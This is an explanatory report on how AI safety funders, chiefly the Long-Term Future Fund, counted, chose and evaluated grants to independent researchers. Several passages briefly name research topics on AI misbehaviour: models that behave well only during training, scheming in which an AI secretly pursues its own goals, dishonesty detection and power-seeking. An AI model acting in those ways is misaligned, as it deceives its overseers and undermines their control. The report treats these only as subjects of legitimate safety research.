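Private grants cause the opposite error. Bergal and colleagues announced in their delayed report on the July 2021 grants that public reporting was now optional for grantees. Of the people who received grants from January 2022 to April 2023, 52 asked to be left out of the public report altogether. Zhang and colleagues' report on the next 11 months left out 13 recipients, who had received $529,819 in total, and withheld the names of another 25, who had received $790,251.

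Fourteen of the 65 grants counted above are anonymous. They are listed with a purpose and an amount, so the totals are unaffected, but it's impossible to tell whether their recipients also received other grants in the sample. The other 51 grants went to 49 different people, so the whole sample represents between 49 and 63 people.

By 2024, Zhang had become slightly more doubtful about anonymous grants. The option was meant for sensitive personal circumstances or research that would be dangerous to publicize, but he thought some people might choose it just because having a public funder is annoying. He found that understandable for each person, but thought it made it harder for everyone else to judge the grants. Another manager disagreed.

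Some people also had two funders at once. In late 2021, the LTFF gave $44,552 to two people building skills in alignment infrastructure, one of whom already had a three-month grant from Open Philanthropy. Adding up the two funders' recipients would count that person twice.

Funding totals can also count the same money twice. Open Philanthropy provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $1.4 million at the end of 2021. Money that went from either funder to a researcher through the LTFF appears in two sets of accounts. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* subtracts Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF for this reason.

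A grant's inclusion in a list also doesn't prove that the money was paid. Turner's $220,000, the largest research grant in the count, had been approved but not paid when the list came out. In late 2021, recipients withdrew from three approved grants worth $102,000, and the managers passed two more, worth $110,000, to private funders. The April 2023 report also has inconsistent figures. It gives its total as $12.6 million in the heading and $12.16 million in the text, and it lists a grant for work on prediction-market regulation at $71,000 in one place and what appears to be the same grant at $138,000 in another.

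Stated grant lengths are also only plans. Peter Hartree received $60,000 for six months of independent study and other projects, but he spent less than expected and made the money last 11 months. The record of his grant therefore shows the correct amount but understates how long it supported him by nearly half.

Anyone can download EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from all of its funds between 2017 and 2025. With some patience, a researcher could use it to make a better count by linking the different versions of each name, and could work out how long each person was funded. The count would still leave out private grants. For the new Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds plans to keep such grants out of the database but include them in the totals of its regular reports.

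## How do funders decide whom to support?

Grant records cover only successful applicants. In the year to March 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received 878 applications and funded 263. A handful of managers scored the applications using a simple system and funded those above a threshold, which rose when the fund ran short of money.

### One application through the LTFF

In early 2023 Joseph Bloom asked the fund for six months' support to study decision transformers, AI models that choose actions by predicting the next step in a sequence. He had already worked out some of the internal circuits one such model used in a simple environment and published a write-up.

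John Wentworth estimated that the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) application form took a few hours at most to complete. The fund first desk-rejected applications that were plainly out of scope, such as a request from a homeless shelter. It then assigned each remaining application to one fund manager, called the principal investigator, who could question the applicant and contact references.

Thomas Larsen investigated Bloom's application and explained his reasoning in the April 2023 report by Bergal and colleagues. He found the write-up solid and thought that too few people were studying the internals of models like these. A reference told him that Bloom had been one of the top three participants in ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. Larsen thought that if the fund said no, Bloom would probably look for money elsewhere, and then for an engineering job at a safety organization.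 He believed people were generally more productive in such jobs than on their own, and encouraged Bloom to apply for them. But the jobs were so competitive that Bloom was unlikely to get one, and Larsen was therefore happy to pay him to work independently.

The investigator then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved it if the average passed a threshold, which the Long-Term Future Fund put at 2.0 to 2.5 historically and 2.9 in August 2023. The chair then reviewed the evaluation, outside advisers could comment, and the application went through a legal check. These later stages probably changed few outcomes. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes the same scoring system, and almost all applications that its managers approve pass due diligence. Bloom received $50,000.

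Averaging tends to favor applications that everyone mildly likes over those that one person strongly supports. If the investigator gives an application 5 and two colleagues give it 1 and 2, the average is 2.67, which was enough in spring 2023 but not in August. An application that all three score at 3 passes on both dates, although nobody is excited about it. The managers tried to correct for this by leaning toward funding when one of them was very excited and the others were neutral. Zhang and colleagues explained this as hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the expectation that a few large successes will justify the total. On this view, one person's strong enthusiasm is a better sign of a possible hit than mild approval from everyone.

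One manager's strong support could also outweigh other managers' doubts. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that runs websites for newcomers to AI safety, applied for $99,330. The manager who investigated the application strongly supported it, but two others looked at it in detail and weren't convinced that it met the bar for funding. The application was approved by a vote.

### Judging people and plans

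The managers rarely calculated how much good a grant would do. One guessed that they made explicit, rough cost-effectiveness estimates for 5–20% of grants. Another had made estimates for whole classes of grants, including grants to independent researchers, and then applied rules of thumb to each case.

A third manager compared each application with an imagined grant that was only just worth making. If that break-even grant cost $20,000 and an applicant wanted $60,000, the manager would ask whether three break-even grants would do more good than this one. The method is fast, but it depends entirely on the manager's sense of what a break-even grant achieves. Managers mainly tried to judge whether an application belonged above or below the threshold, so their scores weren't precise measures of value, and they took less care over the exact score when the decision was obvious.

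For research projects, Larsen asked whether success would help with alignment and how likely the applicants were to succeed. In the case of the four-person team building on an earlier method for detecting dishonesty in AI models, he doubted that the approach would contribute much to a full solution. He thought the team's ideas were reasonable but not amazing, and noted that none of its members had an established research record. Strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, who had led the work on the earlier method, made him much more excited, and the team received funding.

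Oliver Habryka went further in backing people over plans. He disagreed with most of Alexander Turner's research directions, yet considered the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. Habryka had thought some of Turner's approaches would fail, but they repeatedly produced more insight than he expected, and he wanted to reward work that showed he had been partly wrong. He had barely engaged with Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical agenda and couldn't find anyone else to explain it simply, so he relied on positive references and on the understanding Kosoy showed in other online discussions.

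The plan mattered even less when the grant was for training. Gabriel Mukobi asked for $40,680 toward a master's degree at Stanford. According to Zhang and colleagues, some managers doubted his proposed research directions but didn't treat this as critical. They compared him with borderline graduates of MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, and judged him more self-motivated and better at finding his own direction. They also thought a master's student had more social support than someone working alone.

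Judging the applicant more than the plan makes sense when a field has no agreed methods and the evaluator may be wrong about the plan. But this favors people who already have a track record or a well-known referee. Wentworth reported Habryka's view that few applications made a convincing case on their own, and advised newcomers to publish their reasoning before applying. People with full-time jobs have to do that in the evenings, because they don't yet have the grant that would pay for their time.

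### Where the line fell

The LTFF published several lists of fictionalized applications to show donors what extra money would buy. The August 2023 list is the most useful because it ties examples to particular thresholds. A one-year stipend of $120,000 for someone with a machine-learning PhD and a new approach to interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, would have passed even at that month's high threshold. A one-year stipend of $85,000 for a computer scientist who wanted to move into the theory of agents would have passed only at the old threshold of 2.0. The second application was weaker, despite requesting less money, because the fund had already paid the applicant to study machine-learning safety, without substantial results.

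Linchuan Zhang described another common case, a student or recent graduate of a leading university with some interest in the field and above-average ability but "nothing exceptional". Often a fairly prominent researcher was mentoring the applicant and liked the project, but the fund's managers did not. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have been funded before November 2022 and narrowly rejected in the following months. More evidence of dedication or talent could have changed that rejection to an acceptance, but signs of dishonesty or reckless behavior would have ruled out funding.

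By 2024, applications near the funding cutoff could look quite impressive. That year, the Long-Term Future Fund published a list of cases that were all narrow acceptances or narrow rejections. One fictional applicant on the list wanted $60,000 for six months of independent research on whether language models can tell past from future, and whether they might use this ability to behave well only during training. The applicant had published in major machine-learning venues and had expanded a technical volunteering program from 20 people to more than 150. The fund didn't say which applications had passed, and a reader complained about the omission.

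The threshold for funding could also change within months. In November 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of the most promising applications it had turned down for lack of money, each based on one to three real applications. After donations recovered, Zhang told donors to read the same list as examples of what the fund would now narrowly accept.

### Why the acceptance rate fell

The published rates come from two reports by Bergal and colleagues and one by Zhang and colleagues.

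| Period | Excluding desk rejections | Including desk rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 54% | not given |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 50.0% | 37.4% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 23.7% | 19.3% |

An influx of irrelevant applications could explain the fall in the left-hand column only if the managers had become less likely to desk-reject them. One manager did think that spam had increased, but it should mostly affect the right-hand column. Judging by the two columns, the fund desk-rejected about 25% of applications in the middle period and only 19% (153 of 825) in the last one.

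In a separate tally for 2023, a manager counted 911 applications, including withdrawn ones, and 196 grants. Some applicants had probably withdrawn because another funder had paid them. If the published rates also include withdrawn applications, they make applicants' chances of getting funded look a little worse than they were.

The acceptance rate probably fell mainly because more people were competing for less money. Applications rose from 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Soon after the late-2021 report, a manager wrote that the fund was short of great applications, not money. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve and had recently been spending about that much each month. Weaker applications probably don't explain the lower rate, since the managers thought quality had risen.

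The managers estimated that the higher bar they adopted at the end of 2022 would have excluded 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. A cut of that size would lower the late-2021 acceptance rate from 54% to about 39%, which is roughly half of the total fall. The later rise in the bar to 2.9 could account for much of the rest. The stricter standard reflected the fund's finances more than a change in its view of what makes research good.

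The managers became stricter about applications for mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to reverse-engineer AI models, because earlier researchers had done well and other funders and employers now supported the work.

Acceptance rates are a poor way to compare funders. According to one LTFF manager, the FTX Future Fund accepted about 4% of applications in 2022, even though its bar was, if anything, substantially lower than the LTFF's in 2023.

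### One regrantor, or many evaluators

Regrantors decide alone, and the reasons they post on Manifund are often personal. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000 to Forethought, began his explanation with "I asked Forethought to apply". Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a new safety group in Sydney, and said his current view of it was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Larsen, by then a regrantor too, gave $40,000 to a project after consulting "several people who I trust a lot in this space". These grants went to groups, but regrantors can fund individuals in the same way.

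Regrantors can also change their plans without asking anyone. Marius Hobbhahn had planned to fund individuals studying scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. He instead gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure.

Lightcone Commons has several evaluators but doesn't average their opinions. Applicants describe their work, how they would use the money and who is involved, and add some practical details.

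Its rule for splitting costs can fully fund a small project even when funders disagree about it. Suppose a researcher needs $40,000 for six months. Funder A is giving away $3 million in the round and would put up to $24,000 into the project. Funder B is giving away $1 million and would pay the full $40,000. They share the first $24,000 in proportion to their budgets, three to one, so A pays $18,000 and B pays $6,000. B then pays the remaining $16,000, for a total of $22,000. If A had disliked the project, B could still have paid the whole $40,000.

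This protects unusual applicants only if a sympathetic evaluator reads their application. Lightcone Commons doesn't require evaluators to read everything. Its staff screen each application first, giving it a rating of one to five stars, subject tags and a score from Pangram, a detector of AI-written text. A reader asked whether the staff's preferences would steer the money. The worry is reasonable because an evaluator facing thousands of applications is likely to start with those with the most stars.

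The way evaluators are paid may also discourage small grants. Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders distribute on their recommendation. An evaluator who directs $1 million therefore earns $20,000 whether the money goes to two organizations or to 25 people at $40,000 each, but the second option requires far more reading.

### Would other evaluators choose the same people?

If evaluators mostly agree on which applications deserve funding, it matters little who reads each one. Replying to a reader of his 2021 post on independent research, Wentworth described a conversation with Evan Hubinger, then an LTFF manager. The two disagreed strongly about what matters most in alignment and expected to rank applications very differently, but they guessed that they would mostly agree on which ones deserved any funding.

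Wentworth argued that money was abundant. He thought Hubinger's view of alignment was probably wrong but plausible, and Hubinger could say the same about his. Each would therefore fund a project that looked valuable only on the other's view. Applicants would fail only if their work had no plausible route to being useful on anyone's view.

Neither of them tested this by scoring the same applications separately, and the argument fails when money is short. A fund that can afford only a quarter of its serious applications has to reject many plausible ones, and who gets paid starts to depend on differences in ranking. The vote on Alignment Ecosystem Development took place under those conditions. The conjecture may well have been right in 2021, but by 2023 it probably mattered a great deal who read an application.

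### Applicants whom others have turned down

When several funders consider the same people, the applicants still looking for money tend to be the ones others have rejected. This adverse selection is dangerous for a new donor who doesn't know about the earlier decisions. Zhang, who posts as Linch, described anonymized cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023). One academic proposed a supposedly new line of research that turned out to be common in the applicant's subfield. Another applicant had taken an earlier grant and produced no results and no explanation. Perhaps the most common problem was an earlier grant with mediocre results. In rarer cases, Zhang found credible evidence of plagiarism, faked data or mistreatment of colleagues.

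Other funders later supported many of these projects. Some donors told a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) that they had funded a project because they were confident the LTFF would have done so more slowly, but in several of these cases the LTFF had already rejected the project.

The LTFF rarely published the reasons for its decisions. Some were confidential, and public criticism from a funder can do an individual a lot of damage. Zhang also worried that other funders would copy the LTFF's subjective judgments, so that one mistaken rejection would lead to several.

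Someone at Manifund replied that the problem might not deserve much effort, because funders of early projects should care most about not missing the best ones. If one of 100 projects does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest do nothing, funding all of them yields a net gain of 600. But if two do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding all of them yields a net loss of 1,000, and careful screening becomes essential. The respondent thought the first case was more realistic. Manifund had checked with the LTFF or Lightspeed Grants on two of about 20 grants.

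For most independent researchers the Manifund view seems right, since if a theorist fails, the main loss is a stipend. The exceptions are people whose work could speed up dangerous technology or who have a record of misconduct. In those cases, a quick message to another funder is a small effort compared with the possible harm.

The weight a funder should give a past rejection also depends on when it happened. In late 2021 the LTFF approved more than half of its serious applications, so a rejection usually meant the managers saw a real weakness. In 2023 it turned down many people it would have funded a year earlier.

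The LTFF and a team at Open Philanthropy were already sharing some information privately, and Zhang wanted this to become normal among funders. A critic objected that private channels would spread judgments that applicants could neither see nor answer. Zhang agreed that some things shouldn't be shared this way, including anything an applicant had said in confidence and the fact that a proposal had merely missed the LTFF's threshold. He thought funders should pass on concerns about character and about work that others couldn't inspect. This division is sensible, but applicants can't check whether funders follow it.

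### Friends, colleagues and former grantees

One manager of the Long-Term Future Fund acknowledged that almost all of its grantees were closely involved with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, or with neighboring communities worried about human extinction. That doesn't prove favoritism, because people in those communities were the most likely to apply. Proving it would require comparing grantees with rejected applicants, and the fund hasn't published such a comparison.

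Some people have also held several roles in this funding. Larsen evaluated applications for the LTFF and later gave out money through Manifund. Hobbhahn received two LTFF grants in 2022, totaling about $80,000, and was a Manifund regrantor by 2025. Parikh has helped choose grants at the LTFF, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and Lightcone Commons. Because of this overlap, a researcher who applies to all of these funders gets fewer independent opinions than there are funders.

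Funders defend using contacts as a source of information. A former supervisor or collaborator knows things that an application form won't reveal, and Zhang's cases of misconduct show why that matters. The ARM Fund is open to people with no AI safety experience if other signs suggest they could do great work. LTFF managers also consulted outsiders about unfamiliar subjects, but in one of Zhang's cases he found the outside expert through his network, by asking around for an acquaintance his colleagues could vouch for.

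Close contact also creates conflicts of interest. Asya Bergal chaired the LTFF while working for Open Philanthropy, one of the fund's largest donors. The fund responded by looking for a new chair and formally separating from Open Philanthropy. On Manifund, regrantors often disclose their connections. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, she noted that her employer was working with it on new projects. Disclosure lets donors judge the decision, but it doesn't help an equally good applicant whom no regrantor knows.

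### People whom funders wrongly reject

One researcher who replied to Wentworth's post had taken up alignment as a hobby around March 2019, while working full-time and raising children. His first original ideas turned out to be bad. He developed different ones, blogged about them for about a year and applied to the LTFF, which turned him down. The fund's managers told him exactly what was missing, but he had little time to act on the advice. Meanwhile, somebody forwarded his application, and a few months later another source offered him a grant.

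He was lucky that someone passed the application on. People who gave up after a rejection are much less likely to post about it on an alignment forum, so stories like this can't show how often funders miss good researchers.

Zhang conceded that the LTFF made mistakes, including being too cautious. In one case, he was still investigating minor concerns about an applicant when another funder paid for the project, apparently without the same checks. None of his worries came true. He saw errors like this as a reason to have several independent funders, even though having more funders makes adverse selection worse. A second funder can support a good researcher whom the first misjudged, but it can also fund someone whom the first had good reason to refuse.

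Detailed feedback would help rejected applicants improve, but by 2023 the LTFF seldom gave it. Zhang once wrote a long explanation for an applicant but was persuaded not to send it. He thought it was more important to evaluate applications faster and have more managers read each one.

Some applicants lost out even though nobody had judged their work too weak. In mid-2023 the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) put on hold roughly the lowest-scoring 40% of applications that had passed the bar. At least one applicant had heard nothing after four months and two emails. Bergal wrote in *reflections on my time on the long term future fund* that the fund had failed to stay fast and reliable as applications multiplied. After a later pause in grantmaking, EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* said the LTFF would review applications from registered charities first, for operational reasons,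 and asked individuals to allow extra time.

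## What research came out of the grants, and how good was it?

When the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF) managers scored an application, they were predicting what someone would do with the money. Very few people have checked those predictions in public. In 2021, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* reviewed the results of two early grant rounds. About half of the grants it reviewed had gone at least as well as expected, but it found very little information on a quarter of them, and few of the grants in those rounds paid for alignment research. The evidence about the research itself comes mostly from individual cases, which range from agendas the fund supported for years to projects whose results are hard to find.

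### Sempere's review of the early grants

Sempere covered the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019, which gave every grantee at least two years to produce something. He relied mostly on what he found by searching Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee. He counted a project as a success if it had achieved its purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. The table's last column is calculated by division.

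| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,800 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,500 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | $26,700 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,700 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $48,000 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | $34,900 |

The success rate depends on whether it includes the six grants that Sempere had too little information to judge. Of all 23 grants, 11 (48%) did as well as expected or better. Without those six, the rate is 11 of 17, or 65%. Measured by funding, the two rates are 41% and 63%. This gap is wider because the six grants were the largest on average.

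Sempere's own figure was lower. He wrote that part of him found "a 30 to 40% success rate" disappointing, but he didn't show the calculation. His totals left out another five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Counting those five as failures would produce his range, with successes making up 39% of the grants (11 of 28) and 33% of the money. The match may be a coincidence, and this would be a strange way to count, since a reviewer's conflict of interest doesn't make a grant a failure.

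The 65% figure is fair only if the six obscure grants went about as well as the others. Sempere at first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but he became less sure after following up on some of the grants and learning of work that was unpublished or hard to find. If all six failed, the true rate was 48%, and if all six succeeded, it was 74%.

Sempere also had ties to the fund. The Long-Term Future Fund (2020) had awarded him $41,337 for a year of independent research, some of it with Ozzie Gooen, who later suggested the review. Gooen's forecasting project had received $70,000 in April 2019, in one of the rounds under review. These ties don't show that Sempere was too generous, and his overall assessment was not flattering. But people who know this field well enough to judge the work often have some connection to its funders.

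The review is weak evidence about alignment research because the sample contained so little of it. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 report, the fund gave 23 recipients a total of $923,150 in that round. Only four recipients were individuals doing their own technical alignment research, and they received $120,000, or 13% of the money. Other grants paid for a biosecurity summit, a workshop on careers in AI governance, and copies of a Harry Potter fan novel for mathematics olympiad medalists.

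Sempere published two of his evaluations as examples, and neither was of a research grant. Robert Miles received $39,000 to make videos about alignment. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made in the two years after the grant averaged 107,000. Sempere rated this grant more successful than expected, although he thought its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider social change, which is much harder to measure than views. The other grant was $50,000 for a community center in Moscow. Its organizer reported that the money had kept the center going until it became financially independent in 2020, and Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected.

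He kept the other evaluations private, so outsiders can't check how he classified those grants. He thought most grantees had taken reasonable risks, and that a speculative public verdict could hurt people whose projects had failed, especially if he had judged them wrongly. Some of the fund's managers saw the full version and found it at least somewhat useful.

The most useful finding for funders of independent researchers is that people with experience of the kind of work they proposed seem to have done significantly better. In the discussion that followed, Sempere added that most individuals with a research direction had done visibly well, and that the others seemed to have had less well-defined plans. He acknowledged that he may have rated a plan as vague because it hadn't succeeded. He also noted that the sample had only one upskilling grant, so it can't show whether paying people to learn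 alignment research works.

### Evaluations since 2021

The fund made most of its grants after the rounds that Sempere studied. Readers of the Long-Term Future Fund (2023) report on grants up to April 2023 asked what share of upskilling grantees were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund had published nothing on this but was working on retrospective evaluations, mostly with outside groups to reduce bias, and expected to publish them eventually. Quick internal checks suggested that upskilling grants were often useful.

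In another forum exchange, a manager wrote that the fund had commissioned some evaluations but was unhappy with the results. The manager was looking for a better approach and suspected that finding one should be a priority for the next half of the year. Technical AI safety was on the list of areas worth evaluating, broken down by research area or by the view of AI behind the work. The manager didn't say whether the evaluations were badly done, too uncertain to be useful, or unsatisfactory for some other reason.

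In that exchange, the critic complained that several grants seemed to have produced little, including some to independent researchers whose proposals hadn't led to any published papers. The manager asked for a list of the grants to compare with the fund's internal progress reports, which was sensible because Sempere had also found that outsiders miss unpublished work. But grantees write those reports themselves and have an obvious reason to describe their work favorably. A good evaluation would need both the private reports and someone independent to read the research.

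Nobody seems to have published a broad evaluation of the Long-Term Future Fund's research grants before the fund closed. Its closing announcement contained no assessment of what the grants had achieved.

The nearest substitute was an evaluation of the LTFF as a place to donate. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, written for the donor-advice organization Giving What We Can, Townsend (2023) compared the LTFF with another fund that tries to reduce catastrophic risks. His team found no clear reason to prefer either fund and recommended both. The team spent about ten researcher-days on each organization it evaluated, including planning and internal discussion, so it could hardly have assessed hundreds of research projects. Townsend said evaluation was difficult because experts often disagreed about whether a grant was good or bad, much of the work was new, and the field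 had no widely agreed measures of success.

That recommendation doesn't carry over to the LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that the new fund has a different team and scope. The organization plans to evaluate it in early 2027, once it has a track record.

Managers sometimes revisited their own grants in public. In early 2022 Linchuan Zhang recommended $200,000 for three engineers to build Manifold Markets, a forecasting site where users bet play money. By June 2023 the team was working quickly and many people in the community found the site useful or at least interesting, but Zhang had "grown more confused about the total impact or value of this grant", partly because funding had become scarcer, so the $200,000 could have done more elsewhere. A theory that few people have read is probably even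 harder to judge than a working product with regular users.

### Six grants of $30,000

The best-known grantees are a poor guide to the rest, so the sample here is everyone the LTFF funded in its April or November 2019 round to do their own theoretical research on alignment, rather than to train or change fields. There were six such people, and each received $30,000.

#### Alex Turner

Turner was a PhD student who supported himself by teaching, so he was not fully independent. He wanted to spend more time on alignment and promised publishable material for a thesis, building on his work on limiting the side effects of AI systems. His method, attainable utility preservation, compares each action with doing nothing and penalizes the action for changing how well the system could achieve a range of other goals. If the system could score 10 on an unrelated goal after doing nothing, but only 4 after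 breaking a machine in its way, the difference of 6 counts against breaking the machine. A gain of 6 would also count against an action, which discourages the system from gathering power it doesn't need.

Oliver Habryka, who recommended the grant, thought this kind of work was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems, and various researchers he had talked to agreed. Others whose judgment he trusted were excited about it. He thought that without their support he would have recommended a smaller grant or none.

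Turner later produced formal results about when AI systems seek power. He also led a team that worked on steering vectors, which change a language model's behavior by adding a chosen set of numbers to its internal activity. By mid-2023 the fund had approved five more grants for Turner or his team, worth about $427,000. Habryka saw the steering work as an obvious thing to try that might help, and wanted the field to do much more of it. He thought the power-seeking results were worth having but regretted their academic presentation, which had led people to overestimate how strong they were. Turner seemed to regret this too.

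#### John Wentworth

Wentworth promised a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about, and planned to test his ideas against real systems as he went. The Long-Term Future Fund based its November 2019 grant largely on testimonials and the attention top researchers were giving his posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion.

Wentworth mostly published more posts. One of them, *Alignment By Default*, argued for his bolder idea that models might turn out aligned without special effort. In the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report, Evan Hubinger called it his favorite of Wentworth's posts. The project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis built directly on it.

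That project promised working tools, a more concrete result. The fund's public list describes his $180,000 grant from 2022 in a single line, which isn't enough to tell whether he had built them. The work had clearly influenced other theorists by 2021, which is a real result for conceptual research but doesn't confirm the hypothesis.

#### Daniel Demski

Demski planned to finish a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory, with the working title "Helpful Foundations". The usual argument that a rational agent maximizes expected utility starts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, four conditions on preferences. One of them is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

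The paper's strategy had three steps:

1. Apply the axioms separately within each possible world, which gives every action a utility in that world.
2. Require the agent to prefer one action to another if it is better in some worlds and worse in none.
3. Use a version of the complete class theorem to show that such an agent acts as if it had assigned a probability to each world.

The theorem proves so much on its own that Demski expected to be able to drop at least one of the original axioms. The case for treating rational agents as maximizers of expected utility would then rest on weaker assumptions, which matters to people who use that model to predict how advanced AI systems will behave.

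He already had a very rough draft when he applied, and several researchers had been excited about his ideas. The fund's reports from November 2020, May 2021 and April 2023 don't mention the paper or list another grant to him.

#### Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo

Alex Zhu, then one of the fund's managers, recommended the other three grants in April 2019. Kunapuli wanted to learn how AI systems could explore safely by studying how organisms and ecosystems survive constant mutation. Srinivasan wanted to be able to prove what a particular AI system can and can't represent. A Go-playing program, for example, can represent patterns on the board and possible future moves, but not a plan to take over the world. Girardo was looking for the basic concepts needed to describe hierarchies of abstractions, and drew on several areas of mathematics and on theoretical neuroscience.

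Zhu gave nearly the same reason for all three. He found their research directions promising and learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He also disclosed that he had co-founded a company with Srinivasan. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had separately recommended Girardo.

The fund announced that MIRI researchers would assess all three people's work, which was a better plan for follow-up than most grants had. No such assessment seems to be public. None of the three appears by name in the fund's November 2019, November 2020 or May 2021 reports, or in its list of grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Their absence doesn't show that they failed, since they may have received anonymous grants, found other funding, taken jobs or done useful work that they didn't publish.

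#### What the six cases suggest

Two of the six grants led to research that the fund kept supporting. If the aim was to find people worth backing for longer, the fund paid $90,000 for each person it found ($180,000 across six grants), which seems cheap. It later approved about $642,000 more for Turner and Wentworth, including the grant to Turner's team, more than three times the total for the original six grants.

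A renewal mostly reflects the opinion of the same small group of managers. They had more evidence the second time and still liked the work, but their approval isn't an independent test of whether the research was right or useful.

### A slow theory and a quick experiment

Two later grants show how long it can take to find out whether research was any good. In November 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to work on a mathematical theory of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can) and how to align it. Kosoy had already published dozens of posts on the Alignment Forum. Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* contrasts Kosoy's attempt to understand machine learning from first principles with the fast experimental approach of the leading AI companies.

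One part of Kosoy's agenda is infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to make decisions when no single probability distribution describes the world well enough. The agent considers a set of distributions, finds each action's lowest expected payoff across them, and chooses the action for which that number is highest. For instance, it prefers an action with an expected payoff of 3 under both of two distributions to one with an expected payoff of 10 under the first and 2 under the second.

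In 2023, Habryka described the output so far as a series of public blog posts. He guessed that the work would mainly expose confusions and mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, which would help other researchers choose between approaches. He had little confidence in this guess because he was relying on other people's opinions. The fund gave Kosoy another $100,000 that year. It had also paid someone $4,400 in 2022 to study infra-Bayesianism before joining a training program, so the theory had attracted at least one newcomer. None of this shows whether the theory will help anyone build a safer AI system, and there may be no way to know for years.

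Joseph Bloom's research on decision transformers got a response much sooner. Before he applied, he had identified directions in a small model's internal representations that corresponded to its preferences between actions. Thomas Larsen, who evaluated the application, saw this as a possible first step toward finding the part of an AI system that pursues a goal and redirecting it to a different goal. He thought researchers would first need to understand much more about the circuits involved.

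The fund approved Bloom's $50,000 grant in February 2023. By the time it published its report that summer, he had received more funding, and the AI company Anthropic had mentioned him in its May research update. The mention shows that specialists outside the fund had noticed his work, though it is only weak evidence of quality. Other researchers could also run Bloom's experiments, whereas checking Kosoy's theory requires learning the mathematics and then deciding whether its assumptions fit real AI systems.

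### Why citations, forum votes and experts disagree

Citation counts measure how much other authors use a piece of work, and they suit fields where most research appears in papers. When Adam Shimi applied for a grant to move from distributed computing into alignment, Adam Gleave, who evaluated the application, was mainly concerned that Shimi's earlier publications had only six citations. But the papers had appeared in reasonable conferences, including one of the best in the area, and Gleave did not know the subject well enough to judge them himself. He relied mainly on Shimi's alignment posts, and particularly liked a literature review that sorted out different ideas of what it means for a system to have goals. Universities and AI companies give researchers little reward for that kind of explanatory work, so someone could do it very well and still have few citations.

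Citation counts also can't show whether the people using a result have understood it, because they include mistaken uses. Turner's formal presentation of his power-seeking results may have made them more acceptable to academics, but it also led people to read too much into them.

Forum votes and comments appear within days and cover work that never becomes a paper, but they depend heavily on whether people have time to read the work. Participants in the second AI Safety Camp, a program where newcomers try out alignment research, all produced something they could show, such as a write-up or a code repository. Habryka saw no comments on this work from alignment researchers, and thought one reason might be that code repositories take a long time to examine. A popular post may be important, or it may just be clear and about something people already wanted to discuss.

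Tegan McCaslin received two grants totaling $70,000 from the fund in 2019 for research on AI forecasting. By 2021 she had finished a report comparing the brains of birds and primates and drafted another comparing evolution with machine learning. Daniel Eth, who evaluated the work, read the first and skimmed the second. He thought she had chosen important questions and mostly supported her conclusions, but had too little data to conclude anything very strong. He also thought the work had received less attention than its quality deserved, and that many people who would find it useful didn't know about it.

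Experts can judge the content of the research, but their verdict depends on which experts the funder asks. For Kosoy's first grant, Habryka got strongly positive references from independent researchers and from researchers at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Almost all of them thought the agenda was worth pursuing, although not all considered it the most promising. The people Habryka consulted about Turner's impact research disagreed much more sharply. In both cases, the experts were judging whether a line of research might eventually matter, and their answers partly reflected their own theories of what makes alignment difficult.

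Experts with similar assumptions may also make the same mistake. Hubinger cited the enthusiasm of MIRI researchers as good evidence for Wentworth's work because they specialized in that kind of theory. Those researchers were well placed to spot a bad argument, but they were probably more optimistic than others about whether the whole approach was worth funding, because they had chosen to work on it.

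For theoretical work, careful reading by experts with different views seems the best of these measures, particularly a few years later, when they can see whether anyone has built on it. For experiments, checking whether other researchers can reproduce the result and use the method is more informative. Both checks cost much more than counting citations or votes, which helps explain why the fund never did them systematically for grants of $30,000.

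### Why a few successes can't show the average return

Even if every project were judged accurately, the average value of a grant would still be uncertain. Sempere was disappointed by the success rate he found, but because the LTFF practiced hits-based giving, he thought the rate might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought the share of good results was high and took it as a sign that the fund was taking too little risk.

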